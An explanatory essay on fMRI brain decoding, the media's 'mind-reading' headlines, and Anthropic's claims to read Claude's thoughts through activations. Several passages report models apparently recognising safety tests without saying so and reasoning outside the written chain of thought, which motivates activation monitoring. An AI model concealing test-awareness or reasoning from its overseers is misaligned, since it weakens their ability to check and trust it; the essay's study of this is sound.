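# "Mind-reading" headlines about brain decoding and claims to read an AI model's thoughts

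## What is measured when a brain or an AI model is "read"?

*AI system that can ‘read your mind’ developed in Israel* (Jeffay, 2026) describes software that turns a brain scan into a picture of what the person in the scanner is looking at. *Anthropic says it can read Claude's 'thoughts'* (Martindale, 2026) covers research on the internal activity of Anthropic's AI model, Claude.

Brain decoding means using recorded brain activity to infer what a person is seeing, hearing, imagining or trying to say. Interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from the numbers the model computes internally. Researchers in both fields work in much the same way. They record many numbers that nobody can interpret by looking at them, then train a separate program to turn those numbers into words or pictures. A claim to have read a mind is therefore mostly a claim about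 how researchers trained that program and how they know its output is right.

### What a brain scanner records

Most brain-reading stories involve functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects neurons firing only indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. Neurons use more oxygen when they become active. The body responds by sending that area more fresh blood than it needs, which leaves a surplus of oxygenated haemoglobin, as *Making Sense of Real-Time Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging (rtfMRI) and rtfMRI Neurofeedback* explains. Haemoglobin without oxygen distorts the scanner's magnetic field and weakens the signal. When fresh blood washes some of it away, the image gets slightly brighter, according to the review *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations*. Researchers call this the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal, and it is the only signal fMRI decoders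 use.

An fMRI scanner divides the brain into blocks called voxels, two or three millimetres across, each of which can hold up to a million neurons. In *Reading Minds* (Mertz, 2017), John-Dylan Haynes, a neuroscientist at the Charité hospital in Berlin, says that fMRI cannot resolve a single neuron or even a single blood vessel.

The BOLD signal is also slow. It peaks about 5 to 6 seconds after a brief event and takes 12 to 15 seconds to return to its baseline. A person speaking two words a second says ten or so words before the listener's response to the first one peaks, and by then the responses to all of them overlap. Early models suggested that the signal could not track anything faster than about 0.15 cycles per second, or one cycle every seven seconds, but *The temporal specificity of BOLD fMRI* cites experiments in which it tracked stimuli at up to 0.75 cycles per second. That is still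 far slower than neurons, which work in milliseconds.

In most of the brain, the change is only 0.5% to 1.5% of the signal, which is weak compared with the noise. It can reach 5% in the primary visual cortex, where information from the eyes first arrives. Such small changes are a large part of why decoding takes so much scanning. Marcel van Gerven of Radboud University told Mertz that one participant would spend a total of 40 hours in the scanner to supply enough data to fit the group's models.

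It is also unclear whether a change in the BOLD signal reflects a matching change in the brain's oxygen use. In *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025) scanned 40 healthy people doing mental arithmetic or recalling events from their own lives, and took extra MRI measurements to estimate how much oxygen each part of the cortex was using. In about 40% of the voxels where the BOLD signal changed significantly, oxygen use moved the opposite way. During arithmetic, blood flow and oxygen use generally rose where the signal rose, as textbooks predict, but oxygen use generally did not fall where the signal fell.

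This weakens claims of the form "this region lit up, so the person was doing such-and-such" more than it weakens decoding. A decoder only needs the same picture to produce roughly the same pattern in the same person's brain next time, so it can work well even if everybody misinterprets the signal. But misinterpreting the signal undermines any explanation of why the decoder works.

### How researchers train a decoder

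Scientific American's *A Brain Scanner Combined with an AI Language Model* points out that nobody can look at a raw scan and know what the person was seeing, hearing or thinking. Researchers first have to learn which patterns of brain activity go with which experiences. Jeffay describes how this works for pictures. Researchers show a participant many known images during scanning and store each image with the pattern of activity it produced across thousands of voxels. A program then adjusts its internal settings until it can predict one half of each pair from the other. To test it, the researchers show the participant new pictures, give the program only the scans, and compare its output with what was on the screen.

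The program can run in either direction. A decoder in the narrow sense predicts the stimulus from brain activity. An encoding model takes a stimulus, such as a picture or a sentence, and predicts the response in each voxel of one person's brain. An encoding model can also be used for decoding by trial and error. The decoder tries many candidate stimuli and keeps the one whose predicted response is closest to the recorded response. The candidates need not have appeared in the training data, which is very useful for language, where almost every sentence is new.

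At least some of the pairs have to come from the person whose brain is to be read. Haynes told Mertz that people's codes are not completely different, but different enough that it is best to learn each brain separately. Newer systems use most of the same components for everyone and need far less scanning of each new person, but they still need some.

### What a language model computes

A language model such as Claude takes in text and produces more text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer revises the lists through arithmetic that mixes in information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model gives a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

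An activation is one of those lists, taken at one layer and one position in the text. Activations carry a lot of information about what the model is computing, but people cannot understand them just by reading them (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*).

Recording an AI model's activations avoids the problems of measuring brain activity through blood. Whoever runs the model can copy every activation exactly and without delay, and can rerun the same text as often as they like. The difficulty is working out what the activations mean. In a brain experiment, the researcher picks the picture and therefore knows the right answer for each scan. A researcher can do something similar with a model by checking whether an activation carries information about the text the model has just read. But people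 most want to find content that is not in the text, and for that there is no known answer to check against. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which introduced a method for turning activations into sentences, acknowledges that nobody can directly check a description of an activation, because nobody knows what the activation encodes.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers call this text the chain of thought. It is easy to confuse with activations because reporters and companies describe both as the model's thoughts. The model produces the chain of thought token by token, just as it produces the answer, and then reads it back as input. The text can therefore help the model reach an answer, as jotting down an intermediate sum helps with long division. But each token is the result of a great deal of computation, and the written words need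 not mention everything that influenced the answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) makes the same distinction between text that models write to themselves and patterns in the activations that let a model use a concept without writing it down.

"Reading an AI's thoughts" can therefore mean reading its chain of thought or reading its activations. The chain of thought is usually already in English, so it needs no decoder, but it may not be faithful, meaning that it may not match the process that produced the answer. Activations need a trained decoder, which may translate them incorrectly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into the chain of thought, and gives this as one reason for Anthropic to work harder on inspecting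 activations.

Anthropic writes that activations encode Claude's thoughts, as neural activity encodes a person's. People disagree about whether a model has thoughts in the sense that a person does, but researchers can test whether a readout matches the information a model is using, and whether it predicts what the model will do, without resolving that disagreement.

### Picking from a list and describing from scratch

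Reports of brain decoding tend not to distinguish between three tasks of very different difficulty. *Accurate Reconstruction of Image Stimuli From Human Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* calls them classification, identification and reconstruction.

Classification assigns brain activity to a category. Kai Miller, then a neurosurgery resident at Stanford, showed pictures of faces and houses to patients who had electrodes on the surface of their brains for medical reasons. He told Mertz that the signals revealed which kind of picture a patient was seeing with 95% accuracy. Random guessing would be right about half the time. *Image identification from brain activity using the population receptive field model* notes that a classification program can only choose among the categories in its training data. If a patient were shown a giraffe, the program would still classify the picture as a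 face or a house.

Identification picks out the particular item from a known list of candidates, and reconstruction produces a new picture or text meant to match what the person perceived or imagined. The two differ more than they may seem to. In part of a 2023 experiment described in NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023), people in a scanner imagined telling one of five short stories, and the researchers identified which one. A blind guess is right one time in five, and a perfect answer conveys log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information.

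Now suppose the decoder has no list and must write down a ten-word sentence the person has in mind. Even with a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, there are 1,000¹⁰ possible strings, and identifying one of them takes about 100 bits of information. A decoder that does very well at the five-story task could still fail completely at this one.

The second task is a little easier than the arithmetic suggests, because most of those strings are gibberish that a language generator can rule out without brain data. Researchers call what the generator has learned about which sentences or pictures are likely its generative prior. This prior explains how a faint, smeared signal can produce fluent prose, but it also makes the prose hard to interpret. Scientific American's account of Horikawa's method for captioning videos from brain scans says that with earlier systems, it was difficult to know whether the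 brain represented the description at all when the AI could build sentence structure by itself.

Studies sometimes combine reconstruction with identification for good reasons. To score reconstructions, researchers may compare each one with a set of candidate images and count how often the correct image is the best match. The picture in the news story is then a reconstruction, but the accuracy figure beside it is an identification score, which would fall if the researchers added more candidates or chose ones that looked more like the correct image.

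### Seen, imagined and unbidden

The source of the content matters just as much. Most decoding work involves perception, such as seeing a picture on a screen or hearing a story through headphones. Deliberately imagined content is harder to decode. Seeing something and imagining it activate many of the same brain areas, but Thomas Naselaris of the Medical University of South Carolina told Mertz that the primary visual cortex, which scientists understand well, is considerably more active during viewing. Imagining relies more on deeper regions, which they understand poorly.

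Naselaris and colleagues had people imagine paintings. Their models recovered textures, edges and other low-level features, but not enough to identify the painting. The team then ran the hazy output through an internet image search, and the right painting appeared near the top of the results. This is a real result about imagination, but the search engine supplied the candidates, and the subjects were picturing paintings because the team had asked them to.

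Most people take "mind-reading" to mean reading spontaneous thoughts, and there are far fewer results to report on these. Jeffay notes that the Israeli system has not reconstructed dreams or arbitrary thoughts. Haynes gave Mertz an example of a thought that a decoder's database would be unlikely to contain, the Monty Python line about a hovercraft full of eels. Researchers can detect some private states by limiting the options. The Haynes group could tell from brain activity whether a person was preparing to add or subtract, even though the person had not revealed this intention. But there were only two possible answers, both fixed in advance. In 2017, van Gerven thought the field was still a long way from reading someone's beliefs, desires and intentions in general.

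The same division applies to AI models. The text a model is given corresponds to the picture on the screen. A researcher can also ask a model to think about one topic while it writes about another, which resembles imagining on request. And a model may compute something nobody asked for, such as an unstated estimate that the conversation is probably a safety test. Safety researchers care most about this last case, which is also the hardest to verify.

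### Five questions for any claim of mind-reading

1. What did the subject have to do? A person may have to lie still for hours, pay attention and imagine things on cue, and a person can also decline. Haynes told Mertz that a shrewd subject can fool an fMRI lie detector. An AI model needs no persuading to enter a scanner, so the question becomes who has access. Anyone may be able to read its replies, but only someone who can run the model with its internals exposed can record activations.

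2. What data trained the reader? For a brain it matters how many hours of scanning went in, whose brain they came from, and how closely the test material resembled the training material. For a model it matters whether the training included any right answers about internal states, or only some stand-in for them.

3. What did the generator supply? A modern image generator will turn out a sharp photograph from poor input as readily as from good. One useful control is to give the system scrambled activity, or activity from a different moment, and see how much worse the output gets. If it hardly changes, the signal was contributing very little.

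4. How fine is the output? "Decoded" might mean a choice between two categories, one item out of five, the gist of a story or its exact words. An accuracy figure means little without the score that guessing would have earned.

5. What was it checked against? The best case is ground truth, an independent record of the right answer, such as the picture that was on the screen. With deliberate imagining the researcher knows the instruction and has to trust that the subject followed it. With a dream there is only what the dreamer says on waking. A model's account of itself is weaker evidence still if the suspicion is that the model leaves things out, so researchers have to look for indirect checks, such as changing an activation and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes in the way the readout implies.

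## What have the headlines and announcements claimed?

Readers can usually find answers to several of those questions in the body of a brain-decoding story. The mistakes tend to be in the headline, and they are much the same each time. A team reconstructs a picture someone was looking at or a story they were listening to, and a headline writer calls it "thoughts", "your mind" or "dreams". With AI models, by contrast, the company that did the research also wrote the first public account of it and chose the word "thoughts" itself.

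### Film clips become dreams

Newspapers were already presenting research on decoding images as mind reading in 2008. That year, Kay and colleagues reported in *Nature* that they could tell from fMRI scans which images a person had viewed. They also predicted that scientists "may soon" be able to produce a picture of what a person is seeing from brain activity alone. *Mapping the Coverage of Neuroimaging Research* (Caulfield, Rachul and colleagues, 2010) presents that prediction alongside the newspaper headlines that followed. The Independent ran "How Dreams of Reading Someone's Mind May Soon Become a Reality", and the Montreal Gazette ran "What's on Your Mind, Scientists Get a Glimpse". The Independent kept the scientists' "may soon" but changed the prediction from producing a picture of what someone sees to reading their mind.

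The scientists' forecast was fairly accurate. In September 2011 a team at Berkeley published moving reconstructions of film clips that people had watched in a scanner. Big Think's *Machines Close to ‘Seeing’ the Movies in our Minds* asked readers to imagine watching someone's dream and said the scientists were close to doing it, and only then mentioned that the technology so far worked on clips people had already viewed. Another outlet's headline was "Scientists Can (Almost) Read Your Mind", and a third outlet said readers might soon be able to record their dreams like television programmes.

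Hughes (2011), in *"Reading Minds" with fMRI*, quoted those two headlines and called the claim that scientists could read minds "laughably false". Hughes, a science journalist, admired the study. Its subjects were three of the researchers. The program searched 18 million seconds (about 208 days) of YouTube video for footage that fitted the recorded brain activity, and could not create films of its own. The collection did not include the clips the subjects had watched. The team's video of the original clips beside the reconstructions drew 1.6 million views in about three weeks. Hughes complained that few reporters had looked for critical comment from anyone outside the team.

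Hughes blamed the researchers as well as the reporters. On a website explaining the work, the team wrote that it should be possible "in principle" to decode the visual content of dreams, memory and imagery, given good measurements of brain activity and good models of the brain. They thought that data from other brain areas might make it possible to decode thoughts that are not visual. These conditions make the prediction very hard to refute, and it gives little indication of how far off dream-reading is. The team also wrote, without conditions, that their results "will be crucial for developing brain-reading technologies". A reporter who wrote about recording dreams was therefore exaggerating a claim the scientists had made themselves.

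One of the neuroscientists Hughes consulted, Russell Poldrack, thought the study was overhyped but called it "very cool work". Another, Marco Iacoboni of UCLA, objected that the researchers assumed the brain works like an algorithm following predictable if-then rules, and that reading minds with machine learning was therefore "clearly destined to fail". But a decoder can work without a correct theory of the brain, and decoders have improved a great deal since 2011.

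Iacoboni also objected that you learn very little from knowing that someone has a house in mind. They may be thinking of buying it, remembering a lover they met there, or looking forward to dinner with the friend who owns it. A sharper picture of the house would not show which. Most people would want a mind-reader to find out what the person thinks about the house, and the 2011 team had not tried to decode that.

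### The 2023 language decoder

The word "thoughts" was better justified when researchers at the University of Texas at Austin published a language decoder in May 2023. Participants had listened to stories and watched films, but they had also silently imagined telling stories. The university's notice, *Dr. Alex Huth and colleagues publish in Nature Neuroscience*, described a decoder that "reconstructs continuous language from cortical semantic representations", which are patterns of brain activity related to meaning. That description is accurate but too technical for a headline. The notice also linked to two news stories, which NPR headlined "A decoder that uses brain scans to know what you mean — mostly" and The New York Times headlined "A.I. Is Getting Better at Mind-Reading".

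A strong headline misleads less when the line beneath it states the limits of the research. Science News ran the headline *Neuroscientists decoded people's thoughts using brain scans* and explained directly beneath it that the method captured only the gist, had worked on three people, and worked only if they wanted it to.

*This machine can read your mind*, in BBC Science Focus, opened by announcing that a machine that reads your thoughts was "now more science than science fiction", and that for the first time such a machine did not require implants or electrodes. But the Berkeley team had already reconstructed film clips with an ordinary fMRI scanner in 2011, so the 2023 work was new only in doing this for continuous language.

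A disclaimer can also cover less than it appears to. Scientific American promised "a Glimpse into Your Thoughts" in its headline, then said in the article that fMRI "isn't a mind-reading tool". That sentence is about the scanner alone, though a quick reader might apply it to the new decoder. The article went on to describe scientists' progress in getting words out of the scans.

The word "thoughts" in these headlines is too broad. Imagining a story at a researcher's request is a kind of thinking, and the decoder recovered some information from it. But most readers would take "decoded people's thoughts" to include whatever the participants happened to be thinking about, such as lunch, and nobody had tested whether the decoder could detect that.

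### Brain-IT, from abstract to aggregator

The clearest case is Brain-IT, the picture-reconstruction system from the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel, because many outlets covered the same result within a few weeks. Beliy, Zalcher and colleagues (2025) used sober language in *Brain-IT*. Their abstract is about "reconstructing images seen by people", and they criticised earlier methods for often producing pictures that were not faithful to what the person saw. The paper dates from October 2025, and the team presented it at a machine learning conference in April 2026. The stories about reading minds began only in September 2026, when, according to Live Science's *This AI finds patterns in visual brain activity*, the team publicised the work.

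The phrase "mind-reading" came with the publicity. Jeffay quotes the Weizmann Institute's description of Brain-IT as "a 'mind-reading' AI model" that reconstructs a scene "based solely on the brain activity of a person viewing it". "Solely" is a slight overstatement, because although the program gets no other information about that particular picture, an image generator supplies much of the result. Michal Irani, who leads the team, had used similar wording before. Her lecture at the institute (Irani, 2024) was titled *Reading Minds & Machines*, and its abstract opened with the more precise question of whether images a person saw can be reconstructed from fMRI recordings. Newspapers also put the bold phrase in the headline and the exact claim below it.

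MIT Technology Review covered Brain-IT on 1 October 2026, under a headline about an AI "mind-reading" tool that can reconstruct what you're looking at from a brain scan. The headline is fair, because it puts "mind-reading" in quotation marks and correctly describes what the tool reconstructs. The summary line under it went further. As reproduced by Corky (2026) in *An AI 'Mind-Reading' Tool*, a post on the Drudge Retort forum, it described scientists as hoping to reconstruct "a person's inner thoughts, mental images, or even dreams". In the story's opening paragraphs, Irani hoped to learn how the brain works, and perhaps to help locked-in patients communicate or to re-create dreams, while other scientists warned of the danger of exposing inner thoughts.

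Retellings could then become less accurate. Mark (2026), in *The computer that can read your mind*, reposted the magazine's opening paragraphs on an investment blog. The text still described the tool as making a "guess" at what you are looking at, but the new headline claimed it recreated "exactly" what you are looking at. Landymore (2026), in *New AI Can Figure Out What You're Thinking About*, replaced looking with thinking in the headline. The article's opening sentence correctly describes a tool that predicts what you are looking at, but then changes this to "what you're picturing". The line under the headline told readers to close their eyes and let the AI ransack their gray matter, although Brain-IT had reconstructed only pictures that people were looking at.

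The Ukrainian site InternetUA also worked from the magazine's story. The title of its article, *Штучний інтелект навчився читати думки* (2026), means "Artificial intelligence has learned to read thoughts", but the text said that this was not literal thought-reading and that the system had turned a cake into three sandwiches and a dog into a goat. Mistakes like these are easy to miss if you only look at the sample images. Corky's page reproduces a post by Rachel Courtland that links to the magazine's story. She found the reconstructions amazing but added that the sampling "does not include the failures".

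Irani said in a statement that dreams would be especially hard to read because their images change dozens of times a second, while fMRI needs about two seconds for a single scan. Irani added that researchers might one day be able to read dreams if they could overcome all the obstacles. The Chinese financial news service Cailian (财联社) reported all of this in *AI“读心”新突破* (2026), but its full headline ended with the question of whether "dream-reading" was the next stop.

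Some outlets avoided claims of mind-reading. On the Israeli science site Hayadan, בליזובסקי (2026) asked in *חוקרי ויצמן משחזרים תמונות מפעילות מוחית* ("Weizmann researchers reconstruct images from brain activity") whether this was mind-reading, and answered that the study did not demonstrate a general ability to decode thoughts. The article also clarified a figure that many outlets repeated, that Brain-IT needs only one hour of scanning. Adapting a trained system to a new person takes an hour of scans, but building the system takes more. Live Science's headline in November referred to visual brain activity and pictures, and did not mention minds.

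### Where does the exaggeration begin?

The exaggeration has come from different sources. In 2008 and 2011, scientists made ambitious forecasts with conditions attached, and reporters left out the conditions. In 2023, the university's announcement was dry, but the newspaper headline used "mind-reading". In 2026, the paper's claims were careful, but the institute's own publicity used the phrase before MIT Technology Review did.

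Universities have compared other brain-decoding studies to mind-reading too. Purdue University's *Researchers demonstrate ‘mind-reading’ brain-decoding tech* used the phrase "a sort of mind-reading technology" for a system that decoded what people saw in videos. In *Reading Minds (Almost)*, d’Oleire Uquillas, a science communications fellow at Princeton, wrote that a system for reconstructing viewed images was not perfect mind-reading but was close enough "to make you do a double take". Reporters have little reason to tone down a phrase like this when it comes from the university.

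These are single cases, chosen because the coverage was striking. For a more systematic study, Caulfield and colleagues collected every research article using fMRI that they could find in *Science* and *Nature* up to June 2010, 202 in all, along with 38 reviews and commentaries from the same journals. They also found 1,955 English-language newspaper articles on fMRI results in a newspaper database, 182 of which referred to papers in one of the two journals. They sorted the research articles and newspaper articles by topic, and judged the tone of the newspaper articles and the commentaries. One topic was "mind-reading", which they defined as detecting consciousness in patients or trying to decipher or predict what someone is thinking.

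By 2006, mind-reading was the topic of over half the newspaper articles and less than 10% of the research articles. What the study calls higher-order cognition showed a similar gap in 1999, making up over 55% of the newspaper articles and less than 10% of the research articles. A newspaper reader could therefore get a badly skewed idea of what brain-imaging researchers study, even if every story was accurate.

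The 2006 figure needs some care because one paper may account for a good part of that year's total. Owen and colleagues reported in *Science* that year that a patient in a vegetative state showed signs of awareness in the scanner when asked to imagine playing tennis, which fits the study's definition of mind-reading. The 182 newspaper articles cover about fifteen years, so an average year has only a dozen, and Caulfield and colleagues counted a story again each time another newspaper ran it because they wanted to measure overall interest. The exact share for 2006 might depend on this one paper, but the finding that newspapers prefer certain topics does not, because it appears in other years too.

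The study also tracked scientists' reactions in reviews and commentaries, which were neutral or positive about brain imaging before 2002 and then turned sceptical about its methods or social consequences. The first newspaper article with a negative tone appeared in 2004, a year after the first negative commentary. Caulfield and colleagues suggest a cycle in which journals publish a striking study, newspapers cover it, and the coverage brings citations and attention, which encourages more striking studies until scientists lose patience. They rightly call their support for this tentative, because they showed that the topics and tone changed in roughly the expected order, but not that one change caused the next. They also did not check news stories against the papers behind them, so their numbers measure which studies newspapers pick, not how much newspapers distort them.

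Academics don't reliably restrain these claims. A 2024 study in the journal *AI and Ethics* covered 1,017 academic articles and found that up to 91% of them suggested mind-reading was possible. An author can think it is possible and also think that nobody has done it. But a reporter who consults the academic literature for a second opinion will mostly find people who already take the idea seriously. Outside experts may not temper a story either. Erica Westly's report in Technology Review, the one 2011 report that Hughes praised for consulting them, got extremely positive comments from them. In 2026 the neuroethicist Judy Illes, who had no part in the Brain-IT research, called it "magnificent".

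### How Anthropic came to write about Claude's thoughts

In AI, the lab that does the research often publicizes it too. Anthropic announces a major interpretability result in both a technical paper and a post for general readers. The post *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* (2024) described a method for finding patterns inside Claude that correspond to concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) followed those concepts through the steps of a computation. Posts on natural language autoencoders and the global workspace came in May and July 2026.

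| Date | Post for general readers | Research paper |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* | *Scaling Monosemanticity: Extracting Interpretable Features from Claude 3 Sonnet* |
| March 2025 | *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* | *Circuit tracing: Revealing computational graphs in language models* and *On the biology of a large language model* |
| May 2026 | *Natural Language Autoencoders: Turning Claude's thoughts into text* | *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* |
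| July 2026 | *A global workspace in language models* | *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* |

The titles of the first three papers name a technique or an object of study, while the titles of their accompanying posts mention a mind or thoughts. The fourth paper's own title comes from a theory of the human mind.

The posts themselves also came to use fewer quotation marks around words for thinking. In 2024 Anthropic wrote about what the model is "thinking" before it responds, with the word in quotation marks, and explained in the same sentence that this was a long list of numbers without a clear meaning. In 2025 the usage was mixed. Anthropic wrote that Claude "thinks" of rhymes, with quotation marks in one place and without them in another, and it used them when it wrote that Claude does sums "in its head". By May 2026 the quotation marks had mostly gone.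 Anthropic wrote that activations "encode Claude's thoughts" and that its new method helps it understand what Claude is thinking. In July, Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) quoted a company post on X that said Claude can "silently perform reasoning steps in its head", with no separate quotation marks around "in its head". Anthropic's accompanying article described "how Claude's mind works" and how researchers could catch Claude "privately noticing" that it was being tested.

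The methods improved over the same two years, so some change in tone was reasonable. In 2024 they gave researchers a set of active concepts, and by May 2026 they gave whole sentences. But sentences are not necessarily more accurate than a list of concepts, and the wording seems to have become more confident because the results were easier to read.

Anthropic's announcements did include caveats. At the end of its 2024 announcement, Anthropic admitted that it had found only a small subset of the model's concepts, that finding them all would be prohibitively expensive, and that it did not yet know how the model used them. In 2025 it wrote that its method captured only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, that some of what the method showed might be an artefact of the tools, and that understanding a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human effort. In May 2026 it said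 the most important limitation was that the explanations can be wrong. These are real concessions, plainly stated, that a vendor could easily have left out, but they all come after the findings, and none appear in the titles.

The short versions included some caveats too. The social media thread announcing the autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reproduce with their summary, repeats the line about encoding Claude's thoughts but soon adds that the explanations are not perfect.

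The main caveat the press kept was about consciousness. Axios reported that the July paper uses the word "conscious" over 200 times, but that Anthropic does not call its models conscious. The high count is unsurprising, since the paper borrows from a theory of conscious processing in humans. The Axios headline describes a "space to ponder" that Claude has "carved out", which sounds like a room the model built for itself. The space is a set of patterns in the model's activations that researchers picked out with a mathematical tool. Martindale's headline about Anthropic reading Claude's 'thoughts' did at least restore the quotation marks that the company had dropped.

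Some readers were tired of such announcements by then. *J-Space* (2026), a commentary whose full title includes the question of whether this is "Yet Another LLM Mind Reader", opens with the remark that Anthropic seems to have announced this several times already. In *Mind the J-Space*, another commentary, saanyaojha expected "inevitable headlines" about a conscious Claude and judged that Anthropic had "mostly" been careful to claim something narrower.

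### Is "thought" the wrong word?

There is a decent case for applying the word "thought" to an AI model. People often use the word for what a state does, without any theory of what the state is made of. If a poet has settled on "rabbit" as a rhyme before starting the line, we say the poet was thinking of a rabbit. In 2025, Anthropic researchers found a pattern for "rabbit" active in Claude before it began the second line of a couplet. When they removed that pattern, Claude ended the line with "habit". So the model held information that was not yet in its text and used it to decide what to write. In this functional sense, "Claude was thinking of a rabbit" is a claim that an experiment could have refuted, and it does not commit anyone to a view about consciousness.

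Some neuroscientists take the comparison seriously. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write that Anthropic's findings have "several points of close similarity" to the human workspace, the theory's name for a system that makes a few pieces of information widely available across the brain. They also discuss the limits of the parallel and propose further tests. Before publication, they discussed the work with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey over several rounds, which was much more checking than the reporters in 2011 did, and Anthropic's report changed partly in response to their questions.

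If a model can recognise a safety test without mentioning it, people outside the company ought to hear about it. Few of them will if the finding is described as "the activations contain information predictive of evaluation contexts".

However, the functional sense does not cover all of Anthropic's wording. It covers thinking of a rabbit, but not "privately" or the statement in the May 2026 post that models suspected a test more often than they "let on". Both expressions suggest that the model is keeping something back. A model may leave something out of its text to hide it, or simply because it had no use for it there, and a readout of the activation does not settle which. Much as in Iacoboni's point about the house, a pattern related to testing shows that the topic is present in some form, but not what the model's attitude to it is.

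"Turning Claude's thoughts into text" also leaves out the program that does the translating, just as "based solely on the brain activity" leaves out Brain-IT's image generator. Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, points out that the explanations sound like an inner monologue partly because Anthropic first asked an earlier Claude model to imagine what a model's thoughts would sound like, and later training kept the style close to those examples. A reader who sees a first-person sentence expressing suspicion will naturally hear someone speaking, but some of that effect comes from the examples, so the voice is weak evidence of anything.

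A university that exaggerates a brain study wants attention and funding. Anthropic wants these too, but it also sells the model it studies, and a story in which Claude has a mind that only the company can inspect is good advertising. In its 2024 post on mapping the model's mind, the company says it is proud of Claude's "best-in-industry safety profile". This commercial interest does not make the research wrong, but it is a reason to rely on the papers and on outside tests more than on the posts. The word "thought" seems defensible where researchers have changed an activation and seen the model's behaviour change to match, but a poor choice where their only evidence is a sentence produced by a decoder.

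### What readers come to believe

The content analyses cannot show whether these claims mislead people. Caulfield and colleagues measured what newspapers printed, and the *AI and Ethics* study measured what academics wrote, but neither measured what readers believed afterwards. Caulfield and colleagues worry about a loss of public trust, and they cite a 2005 news article in *Nature* for the opinion that the public often accepts findings before the researchers feel they understand them.

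The comments under Corky's forum post suggest that readers react differently, though the sample is very small. One commenter who had read about the "mind-reading" tool asked whether it would "be used in forced confessions". Another quoted the words "inner thoughts" and replied "Yeah, no."

Researchers could easily test how headlines affect what readers believe. They could give randomly chosen groups the same article under different headlines, such as Landymore's and Live Science's for Brain-IT, and then ask whether the system works on someone who refuses to cooperate or has their eyes closed, and how often it is wrong. They could also test whether people who read about Claude's "thoughts" trust the readout more than people who read about "explanations of activations". The second test matters more in practice, because regulators and customers may have to decide how much to rely on a company's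 claim that it has looked inside its model and found nothing alarming.

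## How are pictures reconstructed from brain scans?

Brain-IT and competing systems mostly learned from the same recordings, the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD). Eight people looked at photographs of everyday scenes in a high-resolution fMRI scanner, over 30 to 40 sessions each. Each person saw about 9,000 photographs that no other participant saw and another 1,000 that everyone saw. Researchers usually train a system on a person's own 9,000 and keep the shared 1,000 for testing. Four of the eight people finished all 40 sessions, about 40 hours of scanning each, and published scores are usually averages over those four.

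Most systems use two programs to reconstruct a picture from a brain scan. The first predicts image features from brain activity. These features are lists of numbers that an existing neural network computes from a picture. Some describe edges, colours and their positions, and others describe the subject matter, such as whether there is a giraffe. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) calls this first program the translator. The second program, the generator, then produces a picture to fit the predicted features.

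In many systems, the translator is just a linear regression, which predicts each feature as a weighted sum of the activity in thousands of voxels. The generator is usually a large image model that somebody else trained on pictures from the internet, without any brain data.

### From picking photographs to drawing them

In 2008, Kay and colleagues used an encoding model to search 1,000 candidate photographs for the one a person had viewed. They didn't need a generator because they were selecting an existing image rather than creating one. A correct match conveys about 10 bits of information. The output is always sharp because it is one of the candidate photographs, so its sharpness doesn't reflect detail recovered from the brain scan.

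The Berkeley team's 2011 film reconstructions came from a similar search through YouTube footage. Shirakawa and colleagues inspected the clips from that study and found that many test frames were nearly identical to training frames, probably because neighbouring moments of the same film had ended up in both sets. A preliminary check of the motion features the Berkeley team used showed no unusual clustering, so the overlap may not have affected the 2011 result, but it is more of a concern for anyone who reuses the clips with other features.

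An early system that did draw its own pictures worked on a much smaller problem. Miyawaki and colleagues showed people 10-by-10 grids of black and white squares and trained separate decoders to predict the contrast at each location. They trained on only 400 random grids out of 2¹⁰⁰ possible ones, but the system could reconstruct crosses and letters it had never encountered because it combined the local predictions.

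Shen and colleagues (2019) extended this to photographs. They trained a decoder on brain scans of people viewing 1,200 natural images, and used it to predict the features that an image-recognition network would compute. They then adjusted a picture until its features matched the prediction. This method, known as iCNN, produced rather murky pictures, but it could reconstruct artificial shapes though it had trained only on natural images.

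### How a weak signal becomes a sharp picture

Reconstructed pictures stopped being murky when researchers started using diffusion models, the kind of image generator behind Stable Diffusion. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. To make a new picture, it starts from noise, or from a rough picture with noise added, and removes the noise in many small steps. A caption or a set of features guides each step.

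Takagi and Nishimoto (2023) used the NSD to train one translator for a rough, low-resolution version of the photograph and another for its meaning. To represent the meaning, they converted five human-written captions for each photograph into numbers with CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. During testing, the system predicted the rough picture and the caption numbers from the scan alone, and Stable Diffusion refined the rough picture, guided by those numbers. Brain-Diffuser, another system from 2023, works similarly but also predicts CLIP's features for the picture itself.

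If a scan reveals only that the person is looking at a tall animal on grass, Stable Diffusion will still produce a giraffe with a detailed, patched coat, because it was trained to produce pictures that look like photographs. The patches come from photographs of giraffes in its training data. If the information decoded from the scan is wrong, Stable Diffusion will produce an equally sharp picture of something else.

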